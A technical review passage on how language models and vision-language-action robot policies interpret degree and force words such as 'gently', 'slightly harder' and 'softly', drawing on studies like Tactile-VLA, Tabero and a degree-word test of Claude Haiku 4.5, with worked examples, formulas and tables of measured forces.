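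Adding touch data helps models more with comparing two recordings than with judging one. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) recorded people handling objects while wearing a glove with pressure sensors, then asked models to compare two recordings, for example to say which pillow was softer. Guessing gives 50%. Four models, including Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.4% when the answer was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden. Adding the glove's readings to the prompt as text raised accuracy on the hidden properties to 62.9%. But on questions about a single recording, such as how tightly a cap was screwed on, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%.

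Zeng and colleagues give the example of two balls. Force readings show which one is firmer, but deciding whether either is firm requires a threshold, which the readings don't supply. Measured examples may help because they let a model answer by comparison, which doesn't require a threshold.

### Correcting the number by touch

A starting number matters less if the robot can correct it. Beveridge and Nayar tested this in 5,000 simulated grasps of fruit and vegetables. When the robot used only the average properties for the type of produce, its error was 0.70 N per finger and it lifted 89% of the items. When it updated its estimates from touch during the grasp, the error fell to 0.51 N and it lifted 95%. The uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap, so the size of the gain is unclear. Starting with the properties of the wrong produce raised the error only to 0.62 N.

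A language model can also decide how the robot should gather measurements. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write programs for a robot arm with a force sensor in its wrist, review the recorded forces after each attempt and revise the code. One task was to wipe a marker line off a vase. Both this system and a version without force data developed their programs on a stationary vase, then were tested while a person held and moved it. The version without force data was out of contact 56% of the time and pressed with up to 17.5 N, compared with 1.6% and 12.3 N for the system with force data. Developing the program took 20 attempts, each with several minutes of reasoning, so this approach suits a task that the robot will repeat.

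Correction by touch can come too late for delicate things. A robot can add force after a slip, but it can't repair a crushed raspberry, and a person it touches will feel the first contact before the robot can adjust.

### The force an object needs and the word "gently"

None of these experiments measured what a speaker means by "gently". The minimum grasp force depends on the object, the gripper and the movement, so it is the same for "pick up the egg" and "pick up the egg gently". A weaker grip drops the egg, but the minimum doesn't show how much stronger a grip can be before people stop calling it gentle, or whether a model would give a lower number for "very gently".

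Xie and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a word. When they changed the verb from "pick" to "check", GPT-4 lowered the force for an avocado from 3.92 N to 0.5 N. This makes sense because checking an avocado for ripeness doesn't require lifting it. But the researchers didn't ask people whether 0.5 N was the squeeze they had in mind.

The friction formula doesn't determine how hard a robot should press on a person. If someone says "wipe my arm gently", the robot can use the formula to estimate how firmly to hold the washcloth, but not how hard to press it against the arm.

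## Checking that stronger words produce larger numbers

A robot may still be usable when its numbers are all somewhat off, as long as stronger words produce larger numbers. "Slightly harder" should add less force than "moderately harder", and "drastically harder" should add the most. The differences also have to be large enough for a person to feel. An engineer can check the order without knowing the correct force for any of the words, so this is one of the easiest tests of a language model's numbers.

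Psychologists have long had evidence that people use degree words in an orderly way. Hersh and Caramazza describe an early experiment by Mosier, whose volunteers rated how favourable various adjectives were. Adding "very" or "extremely" moved a word away from the neutral point and towards the extreme. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, used Mosier's data to test a more specific rule, in which the adverb multiplies the value of the adjective:

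value("very pleasant") = c(very) × value("pleasant")

Suppose neutral is 0, "pleasant" is +2, "unpleasant" is −2, and the multiplier c for "very" is 1.3 (made-up values). Then "very pleasant" is +2.6 and "very unpleasant" is −2.6, so one multiplier works on both sides of neutral. The data supported this rule. Cliff (1959) then argued in *Adverbs as Multipliers* that words from "slightly" to "extremely" act as stable multipliers.

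When an engineer applies the rule to a physical scale, the result depends on the neutral point. Force has a natural zero, but 0 °C is not neutral for bathwater. If "warm" is 38 °C, multiplying by 1.3 makes "very warm" 49 °C, which can scald. If the neutral point is instead a skin temperature of 33 °C, "warm" is 5 degrees above neutral and "very warm" is 6.5 degrees above, or 39.5 °C.

People also order degree words on a real temperature scale. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, asked 61 people what temperature they would expect on a spring day in New York if someone said "It's [adverb] warm today", using 24 adverbs. People generally gave higher temperatures for adverbs built on negative words, such as "horribly", than for adverbs built on positive ones, such as "pleasantly". Speakers can coin such adverbs freely, so no list of degree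 words will be complete.

### Ten words and one small model

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Daniel Tabach tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 chooses larger numbers for stronger degree words when it has to act on them. The task was office planning, with no robot involved. The model divided 100% of a worker's time between three activities. An instruction read "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", and the model replied by entering a share for innovation. Tabach ran each version of the prompt 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for 6,620 runs in all. In a few of these runs, the prompt specified exact numbers, and the model entered them correctly every time.

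With no randomness and no information about the current share, the typical (median) results were:

| Word | Share for innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| moderately | 0.45 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

The four weakest words produced exactly 0.50 in every run. "Moderately" produced less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as advice to keep things moderate. Rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was still 0.845 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). A high value is therefore possible even when several words produce the same number and two others are in the wrong order, so an engineer should also check the individual results.

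It's unclear why the model gave 0.50. Tabach suggests that it was a non-committal default, but did not test an instruction without a degree word, so 0.50 could be this model's answer to any request for "more". The prompt also made the task needlessly hard by omitting the current amount, without which nobody can work out how much "slightly more" is.

In a second set of runs, the prompt gave the starting share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. The starting share explained far more of the variation in the output than the word did (0.782 against 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, in separate tests). This gap doesn't by itself show that the system handles the words badly, because even an ideal system that always added 2 percentage points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would produce final shares that depended mainly on the starting share.

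The size of the change is better evidence. When innovation's share started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words raised it about 40 points more than the weaker ones did. At a starting share of 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% it was zero, because all ten words raised the share to 80%. Some narrowing makes sense as the share nears 100%, but a share of 75% could still rise by 25 points, and "drastically" raised it by only 5.

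With the share at 89%, the model sometimes did nothing. The five weakest words always produced a small increase, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led the model to act, and "dramatically" did so in only one of 30 runs. "Drastically", which most people would treat as a synonym of "dramatically", led it to act in 28 of 30 runs and typically raised the share to 91.2%, possibly because the model read it as "as much as possible". More randomness spread the answers out but did not restore the missing distinctions between words.

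Tabach tested only one model on one task, and only with increases. Tabach also chose the order of the words, loosely adapting it from a grammar book, and people might not agree that "significantly" is stronger than "substantially". Without human answers to the same prompts, the results don't show that the model was worse than a person. People may also fail to distinguish some of these words, and on questionnaires some reliably distinguish only about four levels of intensity.

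### The same errors in a speed command

The following table shows how these errors might look on a robot. It is an inference, because Tabach's model never controlled one. It assumes a wiping arm with a speed limit of 20 cm/s and a model that chooses a share of that limit the same way it chose a share of working time.

| Situation | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moving at 3 cm/s, model not told the speed | "slightly faster" | 10 cm/s, more than three times as fast |
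| Same | "moderately faster" | 9 cm/s, slower than for "slightly" |
| Arm moving at 15 cm/s, model told the speed | "slightly faster" or "drastically faster" | 16 cm/s in both cases |
| Arm moving at 17.8 cm/s, model told the speed | "considerably faster" | no change |
| Same | "drastically faster" | 18.2 cm/s |

A person who says "slightly faster" and feels the cloth triple its speed will probably stop trusting the word. If "considerably faster" does nothing, they may ask again more forcefully, and a different word could then make the speed jump.

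Decreases matter more for safety, and Tabach did not test them. Suppose an arm is pressing with 2 N, its limit is 10 N, and the person says "slightly softer". If the model isn't given the current force and defaults to the midpoint, the arm will press with 5 N. Ordinary code can prevent this by giving the model the current value and rejecting any answer to "softer" that raises the force.

### Inferring a threshold from what is usual

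Order alone doesn't determine how far apart the numbers should be. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed an account of how listeners infer the threshold from the word and from their knowledge of which values are common. If most wipes are light, "firm" can begin at a fairly low force and still be informative. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, set the account out in three steps:

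1. A literal listener hears "firm", assumes some threshold θ, and rules out every force below it. The remaining forces keep their relative probabilities.
2. A speaker who wants to convey the actual force chooses between "firm" and saying nothing. The speaker prefers whichever makes the literal listener more likely to guess the right force, minus a cost for the effort of speaking.
3. A pragmatic listener, who hears "firm" and knows how such a speaker chooses, works backwards to the likely forces and thresholds together.

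Suppose a bather knows that wipes use 2, 4, 6 or 8 N, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Before anyone speaks, the expected force is 4 N. Let T be the probability that a wipe reaches the threshold, which is 100% for a threshold of 2 N, 60% for 4 N, 30% for 6 N and 10% for 8 N. With a speaking cost of ln 2 and a setting of 2 for how consistently the speaker picks the better option (both made up for the example), the second step simplifies to:

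P(speaker says "firm") = 1 / (1 + 4T²), if the force reaches the threshold

The listener starts with no preference between thresholds, so the weight of each one is T times this probability.

| Threshold for "firm" | T | P(speaker says "firm") | Probability of the threshold after hearing "firm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 1.0 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 4 N | 0.6 | 0.41 | 32% |
| 6 N | 0.3 | 0.74 | 29% |
| 8 N | 0.1 | 0.96 | 13% |

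The most likely threshold is in the middle, because a threshold of 2 N would make "firm" true of every wipe, leaving little reason to say it, and a threshold of 8 N would make it true of very few. Adding up the probabilities for each force gives an expected force of 5.7 N, up from 4 N. If the bather were talking about scrubbing pans, a comparison class with forces of 10, 20, 30 and 40 N in the same proportions, the same rule would give "firm" an expected force of 28.5 N.

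Bennett and Goodman extend the account to words like "very" by assuming that they add only effort. A listener who hears the longer phrase infers that the speaker had a reason for the extra effort. Doubling the effort in the example, with silence still the only alternative, raises the expected force to 6.2 N. This idea fits their experiment, in which 29 people estimated the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with 40 different adverbs, as in "extremely expensive". Each extra syllable raised the estimate by about 9%, and a word ten times rarer raised it by about 13%. But length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation, and most of the rest came from differences between people and between products.

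Nouwen objects that effort can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict that "horribly warm" is hotter than "pleasantly warm". "Slightly" is another exception, since it takes effort to say but lowers the value.

A robot using this method would need a realistic distribution of values. In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) collected such distributions from billions of web pages. These include speeds, temperatures and masses but not forces, and web text overrepresents what people find worth mentioning. For a bathing robot, a log of its own past wipes would be a better source.

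### How language models compare with people

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could produce human-like thresholds without doing these calculations. The scenario was a tug-of-war game in which the players' strength averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Sixty people, split between two experiments, used a slider to mark the threshold implied by sentences such as "Jack is very strong". The researchers compared their answers with the probabilities that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now long out of date, assigned to thresholds from 0 to 100.

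The model did well with comparison classes. When beginners averaged 30 and professionals 70, its thresholds significantly resembled people's for 17 of 18 sentences, including some with unfamiliar wording like "for a novice". It did much worse with "weak" and "not strong", and usually set the threshold for "weak" too high. People guiding a robot often use phrases like these, such as "not so hard".

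Other early tests were also discouraging. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, tried to rank adverbs by strength using the internal representations of three older models. They got 53% to 64% of pairs right, where guessing gives 50%. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently better.

Newer models' judgments are much closer to people's. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which a player hears a clue and guesses a position between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, the clue "early winter" was meant to convey 70, and people's guesses averaged 76. Across 100 such problems, the best models were nearly as accurate as people, and their average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9. But their guesses varied less than people's.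 A model's single number for "firm" may therefore be near the average user's meaning and still be wrong for many individuals.

The most recent comparison suggests that Tabach's results may not apply to larger models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven probability words. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. A robot with the same kind of bias would pass the order check but still press too hard, so the check can't replace a comparison with human answers.

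Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, then separately asked what number that word meant. The average gap between the two numbers was 15.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6 for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.5. Answering 50 every time would give a gap of about 25. An engineer could run the same test with newtons. If a model calls 3 N "light" but converts "light" to 6 N, its numbers need correcting before anyone tests them on skin.

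Asking models to explain their answers does not reliably fix the problem. It made most models' answers more repeatable, but the numbers stayed too high and the models disagreed with each other more. One small model sometimes reversed the scale in its explanations and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Accurate expectations about usual values aren't enough either. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) found that models had human-like expectations about prices but did not apply them consistently when interpreting what someone said.

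### A fixed table or free interpretation

The simplest way to guarantee the order is to have ordinary code compute the number instead of the model. The code looks up the degree word in a table and multiplies the current value by the factor listed there, as in the assistive system BRIDGE. This applies Cliff's rule to control, but his multipliers described ratings, and there is no reason to expect the same values to suit force.

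Multipliers still fail to give stronger words larger numbers near a limit. The alternative in the table below increases the value by a fixed share of the remaining distance to the limit. All the settings are made up, and the force limit is 10 N.

| Instruction | Multiplier | From 4 N | From 8 N | Share of remaining room | From 4 N | From 8 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly harder" | 1.1 | 4.4 N | 8.8 N | 10% | 4.6 N | 8.2 N |
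| "moderately harder" | 1.3 | 5.2 N | 10 N (limit) | 30% | 5.8 N | 8.6 N |
| "drastically harder" | 2 | 8 N | 10 N (limit) | 70% | 8.2 N | 9.4 N |

Using shares keeps the three words distinct up to the limit, but it works badly for very light contact. From 0.5 N, "slightly harder" would almost triple the force, whereas the multiplier would add only 0.05 N, which the person might not notice. An engineer could use multipliers at low forces and shares at higher ones, then check that stronger words still produce larger forces around the switch. If the remaining steps are too small to feel, the robot should tell the person that it is near its limit.

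A table of words and magnitudes is predictable, and users can learn what each word does. But it doesn't cover phrases such as "a smidge firmer" or "as if you were washing a baby", and it gives the same number whatever the situation. A language model that interprets requests freely can handle such phrases and take account of a bruise that the person mentioned earlier, but the same word may produce a different change the next day, or after the supplier updates the model. There seems to be no published comparison of the two methods on a robot.

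A language model can decide whether the person wants more or less force and which of three or four levels fits best, while code turns the level into newtons. "A smidge firmer" then becomes "slightly harder", and no wording can make a lower level add more force than a higher one. If the person has mentioned a bruise, the model can lower the force limit, but code should stop it from raising the limit. The model can still pick the wrong level, so the engineer should test every common phrase for more or less force from several starting forces, including plain "harder" and "softer" with no degree word. VLA policies trained on force words need a similar check on the measured force.

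## Training a robot policy on force words

To learn how much force "gently" means, a VLA policy needs examples that pair the word with a force, but most robot datasets have no such examples. Their instructions name the task, such as "pick up the cup", without specifying how hard to grip. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *FORTH* that in networks trained without such pairings, the measured force does not change with the wording of a command.

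Several teams have now trained policies on force words, and their recipes are much alike:

1. Record demonstrations of the same task at different forces, with touch sensors in the gripper.
2. Add a word to each instruction, such as "softly" for the light demonstrations and "hard" for the heavy ones.
3. Give the network the touch readings along with the camera images and the instruction.
4. Have the network output a target force along with each target position, and penalise errors in both during training.
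5. Let a controller track the target force.

The fourth step matters because a light push and a hard push can involve almost the same motion, since the object stops the hand in both cases. A network that outputs only positions can barely represent the difference.

For the last step, a typical force controller uses this rule:

commanded position = target position + K × (target force − measured force)

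The gain K converts the difference between the target force and the measured force into a movement of the hand. For example, if the network's target is 2 N, the sensor measures 1.4 N and K is 0.5 mm per newton (made-up values), the hand moves 0.3 mm further in. The controller ignores very small force differences so that the hand doesn't jitter. It uses the same method to regulate the push on an object by adjusting the hand's position, and the squeeze by adjusting the width between the fingers.

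### "Softly" on a USB plug

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, used this method to train a robot to pull out a USB plug and insert it into another socket. They collected the demonstrations with a handheld gripper because people operating a robot remotely usually can't feel how hard it is pushing. They recorded 100 "soft" and 100 "hard" demonstrations with the USB plug, and another 100 of plugging in a power charger, with no force words in the charger instructions.

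The table gives the insertion force for each word. The two comparison policies, π0 (a general-purpose VLA policy) and a variant of it, have no touch sensing or force output.

| Plug | Word | Word in that plug's training data? | Tactile-VLA | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | "softly" | yes | 0.51 N | 2.41 N | 2.61 N |
| USB | "gently" | no | 0.75 N | 2.35 N | 2.79 N |
| USB | "firmly" | no | 1.98 N | 2.72 N | 2.45 N |
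| USB | "rigidly" | no | 2.42 N | 2.53 N | 2.26 N |
| USB | "hard" | yes | 2.57 N | 2.68 N | 2.33 N |
| USB | "harder" | no | 2.94 N | 2.29 N | 2.58 N |
| Charger | "softly" | no | 4.68 N | 6.61 N | 7.37 N |
| Charger | "hard" | no | 9.13 N | 5.69 N | 6.42 N |

The comparison policies pushed the USB plug with about 2.5 N regardless of the instruction. Tactile-VLA used five times as much force for "hard" as for "softly", and it applied sensible forces for four words absent from its training. The force for "gently" was close to that for "softly", and the force for "firmly" was closer to that for "hard". Huang and colleagues conclude that the language part of the network already encoded how these words relate and that a few demonstrations were enough to link those relations to forces.

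"Harder" is a less convincing success, because a person who says it usually means harder than the last push. If the last push was 0.51 N, a push of 2.94 N would be nearly six times as strong, which may be far more than the person wanted.

Tactile-VLA completed only 35% of its attempts with the USB plug, so some of these forces may come from pushing against the edge of the socket. Each word has only one figure, with no measure of spread, so the difference between 0.51 N and 0.75 N could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between "softly" and "hard".

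In another test, Huang and colleagues trained a version of the policy that supplies its own force words. It checks its results and writes a new instruction after a failure, such as to wipe again with more downward force. It had learned to wipe marker from a whiteboard. On a blackboard, its default of 3.5 N left the chalk in place, and it then raised the force to 6.7 N. A robot that can see whether the chalk is gone can therefore start with an inaccurate number for "hard enough" and correct it. This version succeeded in 80% of blackboard attempts, compared with 15% for the version that couldn't revise its instructions.

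### Is 4.68 N too much for "softly"?

On the charger, "softly" produced 4.68 N, 1.8 times the force "hard" produced on the USB plug. The word failed to transfer if it means a fixed number of newtons. But "softly", like "heavy", may depend on the comparison class, here the forces people use on that kind of plug.

The comparison policies averaged 2.5 N on the USB plug and 6.5 N on the charger, which suggests that the charger takes about 2.6 times as much force. If Tactile-VLA had scaled its USB forces by that factor, it would have used 1.3 N for "softly" and 6.7 N for "hard" on the charger. It used more force for both words, and the ratio of "hard" to "softly" fell from five on the USB plug to just under two on the charger.

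A minimum insertion force could explain the smaller ratio. If the charger won't go in below 4.5 N, a push of 4.68 N is about as soft as a successful insertion can be, and the policy has adapted correctly. It could have learned that scale from the charger demonstrations, since the people recording them had to push hard enough to seat the plug. But if 2 N would have been enough, the policy pushed more than twice as hard as necessary when asked to be soft. The 90% success rate on the charger can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether a lighter push would have failed.

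Two measurements would settle it:

- The minimum force that seats each plug. The robot can push with slowly increasing force until the plug goes in, and repeat this with slightly different alignments.
- The forces that people use. Volunteers can insert the charger with the same handheld gripper after hearing "softly", "hard" or no force word at all.

If the volunteers' "softly" centres on 4 to 5 N, the change of scale is right. If it centres on 2.5 N, the policy orders the words correctly but is miscalibrated. Running the policy without a force word would also show whether "softly" lowers the force from the policy's default or whether every force word raises it.

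### Making "gently" by cutting stiffness

Collecting hundreds of demonstrations by hand is slow. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, avoided it by working in simulation. They took existing recordings of simulated household tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tests, and replayed them in a second simulator with touch sensors on the gripper. To get different forces from the same recording, they changed the stiffness of the gripper. Once the fingers have stopped moving, the grip force is roughly:

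F = K_p × δ

K_p is the stiffness, and δ is how much further the fingers would close if the object weren't in the way. With δ at 1 cm, the gripper squeezes with 20 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, 5 N at 500 N/m and 2 N at 200 N/m.

Wu and colleagues used these three settings, which they call 100%, 25% and 10%. They added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the 100% replays, and "gently" or "softly" to the instructions for the 25% and 10% replays. The 100% setting is the simulator's default for that robot, so "firmly" means the force the gripper would have used anyway.

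The same label covers very different forces. In the replays, the average grip at 100% was 89.9 N on one grocery item and 22.6 N on another. At 25%, the first item received 23.0 N, so "gently" on that item meant slightly more force than "firmly" on the other. The difference probably comes from the objects' widths. In the original recordings, the gripper command was mostly just to close, so a wider object stops the fingers earlier and makes δ larger. A person would be more likely to adjust for weight or fragility.

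The replays also show how much depends on the fingers. The table gives the share of recorded tasks that still succeeded when replayed.

| Simulator and gripper | All tasks | "Spatial" tasks | "Object" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator and gripper | 85% | 86% | 91% |
| New simulator, original gripper | 76% | 83% | 77% |
| New simulator, touch-sensing gripper, 100% stiffness | 60% | 42% | 84% |
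| Same, 25% stiffness | 50% | 24% | 87% |
| Same, 10% stiffness | 36% | 7% | 73% |

Swapping the gripper cut overall success from 76% to 60%, even without instructions to grip more gently. Success fell by half on the Spatial tasks but rose slightly on the Object tasks, which involve putting groceries in a basket. Wu and colleagues trained their policies on nine of the Object tasks, where a light grip still worked most of the time, so their results come from the tasks best suited to "gently".

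### What the trained policy did

Each run has two force measurements. The mean is the average grip force during contact. The peak is the average of the highest 5% of readings, which captures brief squeezes that could damage an object without raising the mean much. In the table, "firmly" includes "tightly" and "gently" includes "softly".

| Training data | Word | Success | Mean grip | Peak grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
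| "Gently" at 25% stiffness | "firmly" | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| | "gently" | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| "Gently" at 10% stiffness | "firmly" | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| | "gently" | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
| | "lightly" (not in training) | 61% | 14.5 N | 40.8 N |
| | "forcefully" (not in training) | 64% | 18.1 N | 49.7 N |
| 10% stiffness, no touch or force output | "firmly" | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
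| | "gently" | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

The trained words had a large effect. With the 10% data, "gently" cut the mean grip by 89%, but the robot failed almost half the time. Cutting the stiffness to a fixed percentage does not account for each object's minimum grasp force. The peak for "gently" was also three times the mean, so a grip that averages 3.7 N could break an object that breaks at 10 N.

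The policy in the last two rows was trained on the same adverbs but could only open or close the gripper. It squeezed with about 35 N for either word. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of touch feedback, but the policy also had no force output, so the comparison can't show which of the two was responsible.

Other tests separate the effect of touch readings from the effect of training on forces. A policy that learned to output forces but received no touch readings averaged 30.4 N for "firmly" and 3.1 N for "gently", almost the full effect. Policies with touch readings but no training on forces never averaged more than 3 N, even for "firmly", and succeeded in only 1% of "gently" runs. In a follow-up, *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) revise the explanation to say that the adverb takes effect only when the policy has a continuous force to predict. Touch is still necessary because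 the low-level controller uses the fingertip sensors to track that force. Touch readings also help the policy itself a little, and the best version raised success on "gently" from 45% to 52%.

### "Lightly" and "forcefully"

Wu and colleagues consider the results for the two new words a partial success. Both forces fall between the trained extremes, and "lightly" produces less force than "forcefully". They take this as a sign that the policy has some understanding of force words beyond its training vocabulary. On their conference poster, they describe the forces as matching the meanings of the words.

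A less favourable reading fits the numbers better. "Lightly" and "gently" are near-synonyms, yet "lightly" produced almost four times the force, and its peak of 40.8 N was higher than the mean for "firmly". "Forcefully" produced little more than half the force of "firmly", although most speakers would expect at least as much. The two new words, "lightly" and "forcefully", are near-opposites, but the forces they produced differed by only 25%.

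Both forces are also close to the middle of the trained range. The midpoint between the trained means of 3.7 N and 32.4 N is 18.05 N, and "forcefully" produced 18.1 N. The policy may default to the midpoint for unfamiliar words, as Claude Haiku seemed to do when it answered 0.50 for every weak degree word. Two other versions of the policy, with different touch inputs, produced 9.5 N and 10.6 N for "lightly" and 11.0 N and 11.8 N for "forcefully". "Forcefully" produced more force each time, but the differences are so small that a user might not notice them.

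The average could also come from a mix of light and strong grips. If the policy gripped at 3.7 N in 62% of runs and at 32.4 N in the other 38%, the mean would again be about 14.5 N, although no run would have used a medium force. Plotting the force of every run would show whether this is happening, which matters when the object is fragile. In the follow-up, Wu and colleagues describe language as picking out a position on a continuous force scale. These averages fit that description, but a position on the scale is useful only if it is close to the force the speaker intended.

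Tactile-VLA did better with "gently", applying 1.5 times the force it used for the near-synonym "softly". The two studies differ in their networks, tasks and training data, so the reason is unclear. A policy may not treat two similar words alike. As a simple safeguard, a language model could replace unfamiliar words with ones the policy was trained on before the instruction reaches it, for example changing "lightly" to "gently".

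### Who decides what "gently" weighs

"Gently" led to 8.5 N in one version of Tabero's data and 3.7 N in the other, because the engineers had chosen a different stiffness. *VTLA-RL* (2026), which builds on the same method, sets the gentle force at about 50% of the firm one. "Gently" can therefore mean a half, a quarter or a tenth of the force of "firmly", depending on who prepared the data.

A policy that reproduces its labels perfectly has learned an engineer's definition of the force words, and no panel of listeners has confirmed that the definition matches ordinary use. Tactile-VLA's labels are closer to ordinary use because people produced each force by hand, but they were demonstrating the two levels that the researchers wanted. High accuracy on such labels is evidence that training worked, but not that the policy is calibrated to ordinary use.

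In *Opt2VLA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to wipe a table, push a box against the wall of a shelf and pick up boxes. They defined "gently", "firmly" and "strongly" as fixed ranges of force, divided at about 7 N and 14 N, and used the same ranges for all three tasks. This makes the words easy to check but removes the comparison class. When they tested the robot's grip on a 2 kg box, the lowest force they used was 10 N, which counts as "firmly". Under their definition, it may be impossible to pick up that box "gently", although a person would find the request normal.

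Another way to label data at scale is to have a language model write the words. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, did this for more than 10,000 demonstrations. They prompted the model to consider properties such as fragility and friction, then rewrite the instruction with phrases like "apply minimal pressure" and without numbers. The resulting words reflect how an object ought to be handled, which is a sensible guide to ordinary usage. But the prompt contains the task and not the recorded force, so a demonstration could be labeled "gently" even if the operator squeezed a chocolate rather hard. The team reports how often the robot completed its tasks but not how much force each word produced, so the effect of these labels on force is unknown.

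Better labels could be collected with existing hardware. A handheld gripper fitted with sensors can record the force volunteers use when they pick up each object "gently", "lightly" and "firmly". The median force for each word and object could become the label, with the spread kept as a record of disagreement. That spread may be wide, since volunteers who pushed a robot arm in a study by Tejwani and colleagues used very different forces for the same phrase.

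### Force words on real robots

Most of the results above come from simulation. Wu and colleagues followed up on Tabero by training policies on simulated data and running them unchanged on a real arm. The table shows the mean grip for the policy with the highest success rate.

| Object | Simulation, "firmly" | Simulation, "gently" | Real robot, "firmly" | Real robot, "gently" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
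| Soy milk carton | 25.3 N | 9.0 N | 19.7 N | 13.2 N |
| Coca-Cola | 7.7 N | 4.5 N | 8.0 N | 6.4 N |
| Cookie | 24.5 N | 7.5 N | 6.9 N | 6.3 N |

"Firmly" produced more force than "gently" for all three objects, and the same was true of the three other policies measured. On a real robot, "firmly" still produced more force, but the difference was often smaller. For the cookie, it fell from 17 N in simulation to 0.6 N, which could be within the error of the sensors. The policy completed nearly all the tasks with either word, so measuring success alone would not have revealed that the difference had shrunk.

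Unlike the earlier studies, the same study includes a human reference. Wu and colleagues compared the policies' predicted forces with the grip forces people used when operating the robot by remote control under the same instruction. On the real arm, the average difference ranged from 0.9 N to 4.1 N across six policies. For the policy in the table it was 3.6 N, more than the 2.9 N that separated its measured forces for "firmly" and "gently". The comparison is a good start, but remote operators often judge force mainly by sight, so their grip may not be what they would call gentle if they could feel it. The comparison also uses the force the policy predicted, which differed from the force the gripper applied.

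Liu and colleagues score each step from word to force cumulatively. In 90 simulated runs, their simplest policy completed the task 81.1% of the time. It also set a target force in the right range for the word in only 53.3% of runs. When they also required the measured force to be within 5 N of the target, the figure fell to 40.0%. Their best policy, which received a history of joint torques, met all three conditions in 82.2% of runs. The scoring is lenient, since it allows 2 N beyond each end of a range and the 5 N tolerance is most of the width of the range for "firmly".

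They then ran the best policy 45 times on the real humanoid, and the average force it requested fell in the right range for every word and task. The controller was less accurate. In separate wiping tests, the measured force differed from the requested force by 7.0 N on average, enough to move a force from one word's range into another's. But the measured force rose very consistently with the requested force, so most of the error was a steady bias, which an engineer can measure and correct in the controller without retraining the policy.

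With a force output, engineers can correct the meaning of the words in the same way. If volunteers use 6 N for "gently" on a carton and the robot applies 4 N, code between the policy and the controller can multiply the predicted force by 1.5 for that word. Tabero's controller already multiplies every predicted grip force by 1.6 to improve tracking, so an engineer who adjusts such a factor should check the force at the fingertips, not the policy's output.

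## Making a robot policy obey "slowly" and "quickly"

Adding "slowly" to an instruction often changes a VLA policy's movements very little, even though speed ought to be easier to control than force. Controlling speed doesn't require touch sensors or a new kind of output. The policy already sets speed through the size of each movement it commands. If it sends 20 commands a second and each one moves the hand 5 mm, the hand travels at 10 cm/s. Cutting each movement to 3.5 mm would slow it to 7 cm/s.

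A policy learns the usual size of its movements from demonstrations. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even experienced operators may move a robot cautiously to avoid mistakes, so a policy trained on their recordings can be slow even in open space.

The instructions paired with those recordings rarely mention speed. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) examined the text of several widely used robot datasets. One of them, RT-1, has more than 3.7 million instruction sentences but only 49 different words, none of which describes speed or force. In each of the datasets commonly used for VLA training, fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique.

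A policy can also complete most of its tasks without using the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

Once the robot has seen the scene, the left side is how much the instruction reveals about the correct action, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and using the words doesn't help the policy predict actions in training. Lian and colleagues tested this by training a policy without instructions. On the three LIBERO task sets where each scene has one task, it succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92% to 98.8% for a normal policy. On the fourth set, where one scene can have several tasks, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with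 97.4% for the normal policy.

Speed words are harder for a robot policy to learn than task words. Even if a scene allows several tasks, "slowly" can't affect training when no demonstration includes the word.

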